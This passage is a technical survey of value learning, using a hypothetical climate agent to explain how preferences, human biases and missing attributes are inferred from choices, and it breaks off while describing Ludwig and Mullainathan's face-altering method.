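If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, we can turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. We can also turn the shortest program for the policy into a program for the contrived pair by adding two short instructions, "return this policy whatever the reward" and "set the reward to zero". The contrived pair is therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

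The true pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would have to include the size of every such effect, which the policy alone doesn't determine because it doesn't mark which choices are errors. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture this last step but don't prove it. The earlier steps depend on the programming language, because someone could design one that gave the true pair a very short name. In any ordinary language, though, the extra instructions are short.

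An agent that concluded that people want nothing would at least have no reason to whiten the sky. A more dangerous explanation reverses both the true planner and the true reward, so that the resident loves white skies, high costs and hot summers but reliably chooses whatever she likes least. This explanation fits her choices as well as the true one and is almost exactly as simple, because it adds only two minus signs.

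A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay on possible replies to this result, doubts that the reversal makes any relevant difference. They argue that a business owner who maximises profit and one who does her best to fail at losing money would run their businesses in the same way. That is true as long as the owners make the decisions. But an agent that inferred that the second owner wants to lose money, and pursued that goal without her supposed perversity, would bankrupt her business.

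*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) concludes that any behaviour can be explained either by adding a term to the reward function or by adding a bias to the planner. The climate agent can therefore always explain its residual as either a dislike of white skies or a habit of undervaluing particle plans by 2 units.

### Assumptions about mistakes

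People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an agent will need some too. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests a few, such as treating regret as a sign that something went wrong, or expecting people's stated values to mostly match what they do.

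The most direct approach is to write the biases into the model of the agent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds false beliefs and temptation to the noisy-choice model. Its program takes a simulated person's route to a place to eat and uses Bayes' rule to estimate jointly how much she likes each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how noisily she chooses and how strongly she discounts delayed rewards.

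One model of temptation multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person values 110 dollars tomorrow at 55 dollars today, so she takes 100 dollars now instead. If both payments are moved 30 days later, she prefers the 110 dollars, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. She will therefore make plans that she later abandons.

In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, she takes a long detour around a second doughnut shop. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone trying to resist temptation. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, but the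 7-point margin of error includes an even split.

False beliefs can change the inference again. If the detour also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop had closed. The program infers that she likes noodles only if it also infers that she believed the shop was open.

These are sensible inferences, but Evans and colleagues could check the program only against other people's judgement, so its inferences may rest on the same assumptions as theirs. An agent with an incomplete list of attributes may also mistake a preference for a false belief. If the climate agent's hypothesis space includes false beliefs about how well particles cool, but not a preference about the sky, it will conclude that residents underestimate the cooling by 2 units. This explanation fits the votes perfectly, so the estimate of β returns to 1 and the residual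 disappears. The agent will then try to correct a belief that residents never held.

An agent with a wrong model of human bias can also infer a preference that the person doesn't have. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late after several long nights because she underestimated the work. An agent that accounted only for impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

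#### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody can list all human biases in advance, Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. They simulated people with five biases, including impatience and overconfidence, who searched a grid for valuable squares. A neural network learned how each person planned, and the researchers then used it to infer which squares that person valued. They scored each inference by how much of the maximum reward an agent could obtain by acting on it.

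The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also needs either some tasks in which the agent already knows what the person wants or an assumption that her planning is close to optimal. Averaged over all the simulated people, the agent obtained 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward with the known tasks and 86.4 per cent with the assumption of near-optimal planning. It obtained 79.7 per cent by assuming noisy choice and 67.0 per cent by assuming perfect choice. With neither known tasks nor the assumption of near-optimal planning, it obtained only 2.6 per cent, much as we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's result.

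Learning the biases was sometimes worse than ignoring them, because the neural network only approximates planning, which reduces accuracy. An agent that used an exact planning method but wrongly assumed perfect choice did better than both learning methods on all five biases, as long as the person's choices were not also noisy. When noise was the person's only bias, the exact method scored 8.7 per cent and the network trained on known tasks scored 91.4 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that agents would need a middle ground between learned and assumed biases. They also note that they tested only simulated people.

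More recent work continues to use tasks in which the agent already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using these tasks to learn how to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the planner. Known rewards can also help with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour cannot reveal both what people want and what they believe without further restrictions, but that researchers can infer beliefs when they know the reward. In tennis, for example, they can assume that the server wants to win the game.

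The climate agent could ask residents to choose between two plans that are identical except that one has a new name and costs slightly less. If they pay extra for the old name, the agent can estimate how much unfamiliarity matters to them. The estimate may not apply to particle plans, since people often have different biases in different kinds of decision. It also doesn't show that their caution is a mistake. A resident may reasonably want a government that sticks to methods it has used before, in which case familiarity is a missing attribute. The agent would need a normative assumption to decide whether their caution is a mistake or a preference.

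Biases can also make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person would stay away from both, so her behaviour would not show which she valued more. An optimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger one, which would reveal her preference only if the observer knew she was optimistic.

#### How accurate must the model of mistakes be?

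No model of human decisions will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this question mathematically. Let f be the way the agent thinks people turn rewards into behaviour, and let g be the way they really do it. The main condition for f to be robust is:

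if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε

Here R₂ is what people want, and R₁ is what the agent infers from their behaviour. The distance is zero when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

The two-plan example violates this condition for small values of ε. Suppose that people choose noisily and also avoid unfamiliar plans by mistake, while the agent thinks that they only choose noisily. A reward function with no weight on the sky then produces the same behaviour under g as a weight of minus 2 produces under f. The agent will perfectly predict choices on the pairs it has seen, but it will attribute to people a preference about the sky that they don't have.

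Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their robustness condition must hold for every reward function under consideration, so a model can fail it because of a few bad cases. They also mention experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of bias caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them, so a better model of mistakes is worth having even if it can't guarantee a correct inference.

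### Concerns that can explain anything

An agent can also be too willing to add new concerns. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, study people who care about what their choices reveal. A woman choosing among political blogs may prefer blog x but read blog y because she knows someone is watching and doesn't want them to learn her politics. Value-learning agents also watch people, so this concern is realistic.

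When she chooses x from a menu, the observer infers that she prefers x to everything else on it. She cares about both the blog and what the observer infers, and Cummings and colleagues assume two things about her preferences. She always prefers to reveal less, and if she prefers x to y when both would reveal the same information, she still prefers x when both would reveal some other information. Cummings and colleagues prove that even under these restrictions, which seem quite strong, any choices she makes are compatible with any ranking of the blogs. This remains true if the observer designs the menus to learn as much as possible, and also if she suspects that the observer has taken her love of privacy into account.

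The second restriction applies only when two blogs would reveal the same information, which never happens in a real choice, because choosing x reveals that she prefers x to y and choosing y reveals the opposite. A strong enough feeling about that difference can explain either choice.

The climate agent could similarly conclude that residents love white skies but are ashamed to vote for them. This kind of explanation would fit any voting record, so a good fit would not be evidence for it. The same is true of any new attribute whose value can be set separately for each plan on each ballot.

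Cummings and colleagues recover some predictions by restricting the form of the concern. In their additive model, choosing x gives utility u(x), minus a fixed penalty v(x, z) for each rejected option z. Suppose a woman chooses z from a menu of x and z, but switches to x when we add y. The model can explain this only if the penalty for rejecting y is larger when she chooses z than when she chooses x, so v(z, y) > v(x, y). If adding y also moves her from w to z, then v(w, y) > v(z, y). And if adding y moves her from x to w, then v(x, y) > v(w, y). These three inequalities form a circle, so no penalties can satisfy them all. Because some choices would refute the model, it gains some support when the choices fit.

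The climate agent can require a new attribute to belong to the plan itself, so that each plan has the same value on every ballot and the attribute has a single weight. Under the noisy-choice model, the log odds of choosing one plan over another, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal β times the difference in their utilities. Suppose that residents choose A over B 27 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time. The log odds are about −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so residents should choose A over C half the time. If they choose it 90 per cent of the time, no attribute of this kind can explain all three results. The agent can run this test without knowing what the attribute is, but a dislike of white skies and a penalty on unfamiliar plans would both pass it.

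### What hidden information can and cannot explain

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) show in *Rationalizing dynamic choices* that private information cannot explain every sequence of choices, even though we can suppose that residents knew almost anything. They assume that an observer knows people's utility function but not what information they had, and ask which sequences of choices a rational person could have made.

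In one of their examples, a firm can invest in a project in two stages, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if conditions turn out to be good and nothing if they are bad. The firm pays for the first stage and then withdraws. It may have received good news before the first stage and bad news before the second. Its choices look foolish if we ignore that possibility, because it has lost 1 whatever the conditions and would have lost nothing by staying out.

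Private information can make it rational for at most two thirds of firms to invest and then withdraw. Suppose that a share f of firms do this and the rest complete both stages. If all of them had stayed out, each firm that withdrew would have saved 1, and each of the others would have given up at most 2. Staying out would therefore have been better on average if f > 2(1 − f), or f > 2/3.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove that if no information could explain a sequence of choices, a single rule for changing those choices would have left the person better off whatever she knew. The rule can't use information from the future, so it can't, for instance, cancel investments only for the firms that will later withdraw.

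Suppose that towns face the same payoffs from particle programmes, and that 80 per cent of them start one and abandon it. News about costs and cooling cannot explain this if each town received its news independently. The result shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, so the towns may have disliked the sky once they saw it, but they may also have been biased. The independence condition is needed because if every town heard the same good news and then the same bad news, all could reasonably have withdrawn.

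An agent can sometimes learn about people's preferences without knowing what information they had. For example, suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, but waiting multiplies its earnings by δ, a number below 1. Choosing today by coin toss earns 4 on average whichever technology is right, and waiting earns at most 5δ. So if a rational firm waits, δ must be at least 0.8, whatever information the firm had.

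For a single vote, private information can explain a choice only if that choice would be best under some belief about the world. The agent can therefore look for ballots where A is ahead by at least 1 unit on cost and cooling in every possible outcome, perhaps because someone has guaranteed its price and results. Residents should then choose A at least 73 per cent of the time, whatever they privately know about cost and cooling. If they trust the guarantee and still choose A only 27 per cent of the time, something other than cost and cooling is putting them off.

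### Changing one thing at a time

The agent will usually have to change something about the choice to find out which explanation is right. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bias in people who use AI systems, describes how a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one, so an agent that only watches may be unable to distinguish them. In the two-plan example, a different change should bring residents back to A under each explanation. The table gives the percentage who would choose A after each change, with everything else kept the same, in the pairs where A whitens the sky.

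| Explanation | A is familiar | Residents learn how well A cools | Completion is certain | A is on every ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of white skies | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Distrust of unfamiliar plans | 73 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| False belief about cooling | 27 | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| Knowledge of abandoned programmes | 27 | 27 | 73 | 27 |
| A missing from most ballots | 27 | 27 | 27 | 73 |

Real tests rarely isolate one explanation. A leaflet about how well particles cool also makes them more familiar, so if support rises to 73 per cent, the agent won't know whether the information about cooling or the familiarity was responsible. To find out, it could send other residents an equally long leaflet about particles that doesn't mention cooling. Several explanations may also be true at once, and then each change would have only a partial effect. Even if support stays at 27 per cent throughout,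 the cause may be some other property that particle plans share.

The agent should also give residents time to reflect. A dislike that disappears after a week's thought may have been a first reaction to an alarming word, while one that lasts is more likely to be a real preference. But it is hard to arrange reflection without influencing the result. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people to judge what was rational in a well-known puzzle about risky choices, then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds. They also cite research that found the order of questions can change what people say they value.

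The agent could give half the residents the case for particles first and the other half the case against first, and allow both groups the same time to think. If the groups still disagree after hearing both cases, the order of the arguments has affected their answers, and the agent can't take either group's votes as a settled preference. If both groups still reject the white sky, the agent has better reason to add an attribute to its list. It is still making a normative assumption, which people's behaviour cannot confirm, that their considered choices reflect what they want better than their first reactions do.

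## Building a new attribute from the choices alone

An agent that has decided to add an attribute to its list still doesn't know how much of it each plan has. It can estimate these amounts from the votes, along with the attribute's weight. A latent attribute is one that a model adds in this way, without a name or measured values.

Suppose plan A comes in ten versions, five of which whiten the sky, and residents vote on each version against the same plan B. With the same utilities as before, residents choose the versions that leave the sky clear 73 per cent of the time and the whitening versions 27 per cent. The agent can tell the versions apart by name but has no record of what they do to the sky.

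### Attributes without names

The simplest latent attribute is a mark that each option either has or lacks. A single attribute can mark ten options in 1,024 ways, and the agent doesn't know how many attributes to look for. So it needs a prior over tables with a row for each option and a column for each attribute, with no limit on the number of columns.

The Indian buffet process, introduced in 2005, is a prior of this kind. It is named after a story about customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. Each customer represents an option and each dish represents an attribute. An option has an attribute if its customer takes that dish.

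1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean α.
2. The i-th customer takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, where m is the number of them who took it.
3. The same customer then tries some new dishes, drawing their number from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i.

If α is 2, the second customer takes each of the first customer's dishes with probability one half and adds one new dish on average. The third adds two thirds of a dish on average, and so on. The expected number of attributes for N options is therefore

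α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The sum in brackets is the N-th harmonic number. For ten options the sum is about 2.93, so the expected number of attributes is about 5.9. For a hundred options the expected number of attributes is only 10.4. Each customer takes α dishes on average, however late they arrive, and the order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of any pattern of shared dishes.

This prior gives an unanticipated attribute a small probability instead of zero, so votes can raise it. With α at 2, the probability that some attribute marks exactly the five whitening versions is about 1 in 630. A model that includes the sky has a log loss 0.111 lower than one that ignores it, so each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the model with the sky by about 1.12 on average. If the agent already knew the weight, about 58 votes would make up for the low prior.

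#### A model of choice with unknown attributes

Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, combine the Indian buffet process with elimination by aspects, a theory of choice from psychology. According to this theory, someone buying a phone thinks of an attribute, such as a long battery life, and rejects every phone without it. She repeats this with other attributes until one phone is left, and the more important an attribute is, the more likely she is to think of it. For two options, i and j, the rule is

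P(i over j) = W(i, not j) / (W(i, not j) + W(j, not i))

Here W(i, not j) is the total weight of the attributes that i has and j lacks. Attributes that both options have do not affect the choice. If no two options share an attribute, the rule is the same as the noisy-choice model, with W equal to exp(βU).

Choices alone can show that two options have something in common, as in an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. A traveller likes Paris and Rome equally. One travel agency offers a trip to each city, and another offers the same trips with a small bonus. She always takes the bonus when the city is the same, but it is too small to sway her between cities, so she chooses Paris with the bonus over plain Rome only about half the time. A model with one score per trip can't reproduce this. Plain Paris and plain Rome would need equal scores, and Paris with the bonus would need a far higher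 score than plain Paris, so it would nearly always beat plain Rome too. Her choices make sense if the two Paris trips share an attribute that cancels out when she compares them.

Görür and colleagues simulated 100 choices for each of the six pairs of trips and gave their program only the results. The program starts with a random table and random weights, then revises the table one entry at a time. To decide whether an option has an attribute that m of the other options have, it compares two numbers:

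- with the mark: m × P(choices | mark)
- without the mark: (N − m) × P(choices | no mark)

It then sets the entry at random, with probabilities proportional to these numbers. It also tries adding new attributes that belong to only one option, adjusts the weights, and begins another round. After enough rounds, each table appears with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

The program found that the two Paris trips had something in common, as did the two Rome trips, but it represented the bonus as two separate attributes with similar weights, one for each city. More data would not have corrected this, because one shared bonus and two separate bonuses of equal weight predict the same choices. In a choice between the two bonus trips, the bonuses cancel out either way.

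Görür and colleagues also used real data from a 1971 experiment in which people saw pairs of celebrities and said which one they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. The researchers left out each of the 36 pairs in turn and predicted the choices for that pair from the rest. Predicting an even split for every pair gave an error of 17.57, and the lowest achievable error was 2.89. A model with one score per celebrity had an error of 4.66 and was 88 per cent complete. A model given the three professions had an error of 3.95 and the model with latent attributes had an error of 3.92, so both were 93 per cent complete.

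The latent model therefore predicted people's choices as well as if someone had given it the professions. However, it typically used 30 to 50 attributes, and the researchers could not find the professions among them. They don't consider this a failure, because they wanted to predict choices, not find the "true" features. But a value-learning agent needs something close to the true attributes, since it will search for plans that nobody has voted on.

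#### Marking the plans that whiten the sky

We can apply the same rule to the ten versions of plan A. Suppose that A's better cost and cooling count as one attribute with a weight of 2.72, and that B has an attribute of its own with a weight of 1. When A leaves the sky blue, residents choose it with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent. For that probability to fall to 27 per cent when A whitens the sky, B needs a further attribute with a weight of 6.39, which the blue-sky versions of A share and the whitening versions lack. Because weights in this model are always positive, the new attribute belongs to the plans that leave the sky blue.

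An agent that prefers its own weighted sum could add the mark there and allow its weight to be negative. Giving the whitening versions a mark worth minus 2 is then equivalent to giving B and the clear versions a mark worth plus 2. Either way, the agent learns that residents prefer one group of plans to the other, but not what the plans in either group share.

The agent could fit the votes equally well without a shared attribute, by giving each version its own unexplained bonus or penalty. But five separate penalties would all have to be about 2, and one mark with one weight explains that more simply. The evidence for a shared attribute is therefore weaker than in the Paris example, where no set of separate scores could fit the traveller's choices.

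The agent also has to work out which versions share the mark. If it already knows that the mark lowers utility by 2, each vote against a version multiplies the odds that the version has the mark by 2.72, and each vote for it divides them by 2.72. Starting from even odds, seven votes against and three for leave odds of about 55 to 1 that the version has the mark. With ten votes on each version, about one version in ten would have a tied vote or a majority pointing to the wrong answer. With 30 votes on each, fewer than 1 per cent would.

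The marks also depend on the model of choice. Suppose residents vote between a clear version of A and an otherwise identical whitening version. The noisy-choice model predicts that 88 per cent will choose the clear one. Elimination by aspects predicts that all of them will, since the clear version has everything the other has and more. Görür and colleagues assume that people choose at random 1 per cent of the time, which lowers this to 99.5 per cent. An agent using the wrong rule could posit extra attributes just to explain the difference.

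### Attributes built from known parts

An agent can combine properties it already records but doesn't yet value, rather than invent marks. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start with a large collection of simple components and join the relevant ones with "and".

Suppose the climate agent records whether a plan uses reflective material and whether it puts anything into the stratosphere. White roofs are reflective but on the ground, and weather balloons reach the stratosphere but reflect very little. Only a plan with both properties whitens the sky, which is what residents object to. A weighted sum of the two components can't represent this objection. The least-squares fit gives each component a weight of minus 1, which penalises white roofs and weather balloons even though residents have nothing against them. A new attribute, "reflective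 and in the stratosphere", fits exactly with a weight of minus 2.

The algorithm of Levine and colleagues alternates between two steps. First it finds a reward for every state that would make the observed behaviour optimal, while staying as close as possible to what the current attributes can express. Then it splits the states using yes-or-no questions about the components, so that states with similar rewards end up together. Each chain of answers becomes an attribute for the next round.

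One test of the algorithm used a simulated highway with two drivers, a "lawful" one who did not speed in the right-hand lane and an "outlaw" who did not speed near police cars. On a new stretch of road, the algorithm mispredicted 22.9 per cent of the lawful driver's actions, compared with 27.0 per cent for a method that gave each component its own weight and 42.7 per cent for random behaviour. The two methods differed much more in average speed. The lawful driver averaged 2.41 and the algorithm 2.31. The weighted method could not handle the many irrelevant components, so it soon slowed to the lowest speed and stayed there, averaging only 1.07.

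Another method in the comparison started with a speed component that the researchers knew was relevant. The method matched the lawful driver's average speed to two decimal places but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. An agent can reproduce an overall statistic of someone's behaviour and still miss the rule that person cares about.

#### Finding short combinations

Each component can appear in a combination, appear with a "not" in front of it, or be absent, so M components allow up to 3 to the power M combinations. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) searches among them using a version of the Indian buffet process in which the components are the customers and the combinations are the dishes. The prior favours using few components, and the program learns the combinations and their weights together from noisy behaviour.

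One test took place on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The components were statements such as "the nearest object of colour 1 is less than 3 steps away". Four colours give 128 such statements, which allow about 10^61 combinations. The simulated expert gained 1 unit of reward for being within 3 steps of colour 1 and within 2 steps of colour 2, and lost 2 units for being within 3 steps of colour 1 but not within 2 steps of colour 2.

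Choi and Kim's program described the reward with four combinations, while Levine and colleagues' older algorithm used 21. Two of the four were exactly the expert's rules, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53. The third repeated the penalty with an irrelevant condition about colour 3, and the fourth had a weight of only 0.51. Someone reading the list could have worked out most of what the expert wanted, a clear advantage over the 30 to 50 marks for the celebrities.

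Choi and Kim also simulated a driver who went as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. Given 31 components and 200 steps of driving, their program recovered a reward close to the true one. The 2010 algorithm did not, although it had done well on the highway test in its original paper. Choi and Kim also report that their program predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers with high accuracy, using components such as speed limits and the angles of turns.

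All of this assumes that an expert has supplied every component that might be relevant. Choi and Kim call this a "small assumption", which it may be for a taxi company, but supplying those components is most of the problem for the climate agent. If its records don't include reflective material or the stratosphere, no combination of the remaining components will describe the plans that whiten the sky. Building attributes from parts can therefore help an agent only if it already records the right facts and doesn't know that people care about them.

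### Learning utility from whole descriptions

An agent can also skip the list of attributes and learn a utility function over everything it records about an option. Deep inverse reinforcement learning does this with a neural network that takes in a raw description of the option and outputs a reward. The description might be the positions of a robot's joints and the objects around it, or the full text of a climate plan. The network's settings, θ, start at random, and training changes them so that the noisy-choice model gives higher probability to the choices people made.

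For a choice between two options with β at 1, the change is in the direction

(1 − p) × (∇U(chosen) − ∇U(rejected))

where p is the probability that the network gave to the chosen option, and ∇U is the direction in θ that raises the utility of an option fastest. Each choice thus raises the utility of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected one, and surprising choices have more effect. If the network expects residents to choose A 73 per cent of the time, a vote for B changes it 2.7 times as much as a vote for A. After many votes against whitening plans, it will give a lower utility to descriptions like theirs. In effect it has constructed an attribute, but the attribute has no separate place in the network and no label.

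A model this flexible needs a lot of data, because it has to learn both what the attribute is and how much it matters to the person from the same examples. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe deep inverse reinforcement learning as the recent response to corrections that a robot's known attributes can't explain. They instead had people teach the robot the missing attribute directly, and report that this needed less data and produced a reward that generalised better. They tested this with a robot arm and with users in a simulation.

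A Gaussian process, an alternative to a neural network, is a probability distribution over functions, usually one in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. It therefore also gives a measure of uncertainty for an option unlike any in the data. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) used one to learn rewards that are not weighted sums of the given attributes, and to estimate how relevant each attribute is. In Choi and Kim's tests, this method did about as well as Choi and Kim's own method on the coloured grid and slightly better on the highway, but worse when the expert on the grid sometimes acted at random.

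#### Every combination at once

In *Unstructuring User Preferences*, Domshlak and Joachims (2005) include every combination of attribute values instead of searching for combinations. Their example is a buyer looking through a database of used cars. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 59,048 non-empty combinations of values, such as "red", "sports car" and "red sports car", and each combination gets its own weight. They prove that a sum of these weights can represent any preference ordering over the listed descriptions, because it can give every complete description its own weight.

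Far too many weights would fit a handful of statements, so they choose the smallest ones that satisfy every stated preference by a clear margin:

minimise ½ × (sum of the squared weights), subject to U(better) ≥ U(worse) + 1

The program never has to write out the weights. It needs only the number of combinations that two cars share. Two cars that agree on seven attributes share 2^7, or 128, combinations, counting the empty one. The computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially.

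Domshlak and Joachims observe that a database's attributes may not be the criteria the buyer uses. They argue that if she can express her preferences in terms of the listed attributes, her real criteria must be encodable in those terms, and one of the combinations of attributes will match that encoding. But this argument fails for the ten versions of plan A. They all have the same cost and cooling, so they get the same utility however the method combines the two.

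### More than one hidden utility

Sometimes the hidden structure is a grouping of the people who choose. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) assume that a population contains several groups, each with its own typical utility function, and that nobody has recorded who belongs to which. They apply this to prenatal testing, where an outcome combines five attributes, including the kind of test, the health of the fetus and the chance of a future pregnancy. Removing very unlikely combinations leaves 66 outcomes. Interviewers could cover about ten an hour, so covering all 66 would take more than six hours.

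Their method starts from a database of such interviews. It looks for a way to write the utility function as a sum of smaller parts, each involving only a few attributes, and estimates the typical values and their spread for each group of patients. It uses a new patient's answers to infer which group she probably belongs to, and fills in what she hasn't said with that group's typical values. Chajewska and Koller report good estimates from significantly fewer questions.

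This would help the agent when residents disagree about the sky, with half weighing a white sky at minus 2 and half at plus 2. If the agent has a record of the sky and several votes from each resident, it can separate the two groups quickly, because someone who dislikes white skies is about 15 times more likely than someone who likes them to vote against a version of A that whitens the sky. But the method only estimates how people differ over attributes already on the list, and doesn't add new ones.

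A single person may also have several utility functions that conflict. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulate someone with two. Each option is a number between 1 and 9, and she rejects an option from a pair only if the other is better on both utilities. She chooses 6.8, which has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, over 2.8, which has 7.25 and 1.79. She keeps both 6.8 and 5.2, because 5.2 has utilities of 9.10 and 8.88, so it is worse on the first but better on the second.

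The pairs she refuses to decide between are evidence of a second utility, because if she had only one and could tell the options apart, she would always choose. Benavoli and colleagues used Gaussian processes to learn the two utility functions from 100 such choices among 60 options. They recovered both functions except for their scale, which no choices could determine, because rescaling a function without changing the order of the options leads to the same decisions.

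Recovering two hidden functions from 100 choices is impressive, but three features of the set-up made it easier. The researchers gave the program the correct number of utilities, two. Both utilities varied smoothly along a number line that the program had access to. The person could also say that neither option was better.

The last of these matters most for the climate agent, because an ordinary ballot forces residents to choose. If a resident settles the conflict between her utilities with the same weights in every vote, her votes depend only on the weighted total, and the agent can't split the total back into its parts. If the weights change between votes, she will sometimes reverse her choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose in this way will look irrational to a machine that assumes a single utility function. Ballots that let residents mark two plans as incomparable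 would preserve some evidence of the conflict.

### Applying the attribute to a new plan

Any of these methods may predict votes on familiar plans, but the agent is meant to recommend plans, including new ones. Suppose someone proposes an eleventh version of A. Five of the first ten versions have the mark, so the Indian buffet process gives the new one a 5 in 11 chance of having it. The agent therefore predicts that residents will choose the new version 52 per cent of the time. The true figure is either 73 or 27 per cent, depending on the sky, and even perfect knowledge of the first ten versions doesn't help the agent tell which.

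The other methods can do better because they tie utility to something the agent can observe about a plan before anyone votes on it. Levine and colleagues claim that their constructed attributes carry over to any new environment in which the components are well defined. Choi and Kim tested this on ten new grids for each grid their program had learned from.

| Method | What the agent must observe | Data in one experiment | Use on a new option |
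|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed marks (Görür and colleagues) | Which option people chose, by name | 600 choices among four trips | Only the general frequency of the mark |
| Combined components (Choi and Kim) | Every relevant component | 50 walks of 20 steps each | Works wherever the components are recorded |
| All combinations (Domshlak and Joachims) | Attributes that separate the options | Stated preferences between cars | Works for any listed description |
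| Two hidden utilities (Benavoli and colleagues) | A description along which utility varies smoothly, and undecided pairs | 100 choices among 60 options | Works best near options already seen |

The amounts of data aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, but they do show what each method assumes in exchange for needing less data. Unnamed marks require no description, but the agent has to collect votes on every new option separately. A neural network can score any description, but it may score a new plan badly if the plan differs from all the earlier ones. If the next plan whitens the sky with orbiting mirrors, a network that has learned to give "reflective particles" a low score may not give the mirrors one.

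An agent could combine the two approaches by first using the votes to mark the plans, then searching its wider records, perhaps photographs and written descriptions, for a property that distinguishes the marked plans from the others. If it found one, it could check a new plan for that property before the vote.

With only ten plans, though, some properties will match the marks by chance. An irrelevant property that each plan has with probability one half has about a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the agent checks a thousand such independent properties, it should expect about two false matches. More votes on the same ten plans would make the marks more certain but wouldn't remove the false matches. With 30 different plans, the chance of even one false match among the thousand properties would be about two in a million.

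## Finding the new attribute in images and text

Photographs and written descriptions record far more about people's options than any list of attributes, so they may contain the missing attribute even if nobody has thought of it. Researchers have found new attributes in records of real decisions. They trained a flexible model on the full records, found that it detected patterns that the known attributes did not explain, and then tried to identify those patterns.

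### What judges see in a face

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data covered about 51,000 arrests between 2017 and 2020, each with the defendant's record and police photograph. Judges detained 23 per cent of the defendants.

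The known facial attributes included age, sex, race, skin tone and four impressions that psychologists had linked to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Paid raters scored the photographs for whatever the official records lacked. Ludwig and Mullainathan also wanted to cover anything that people notice in a face but can't put into words, so they showed people pairs of photographs and asked which defendant the judge had detained. People guessed correctly 51.4 per cent of the time.

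A neural network that used only the photographs explained 3.3 per cent of the variation in judges' decisions, compared with 1.6 per cent for all the known facial attributes together and 0.25 per cent for people's guesses. These figures are small because judges' decisions are hard to predict. Even a model that used both the photographs and the official records explained only 11 per cent.

Another measure of prediction is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen detained defendant than to a randomly chosen released one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The model that used only photographs reached 0.625, and the model that used both photographs and records reached 0.780, so the photographs alone achieved 45 per cent of the combined model's improvement over guessing. The known attributes clearly left part of the detention decisions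 unexplained, and the missing information was somewhere in the photographs.

#### Altering the faces

Nobody can identify an attribute by inspecting a network's millions of parameters. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that highlighting the pixels that affect the prediction most, a common technique, didn't help. On a network that predicted age, the technique highlighted almost the whole face and couldn't show how the highlighted parts would have to change to make someone look older.

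They decided to change the faces instead:

1. They trained a generative adversarial network to produce realistic synthetic photographs. It has two parts, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.
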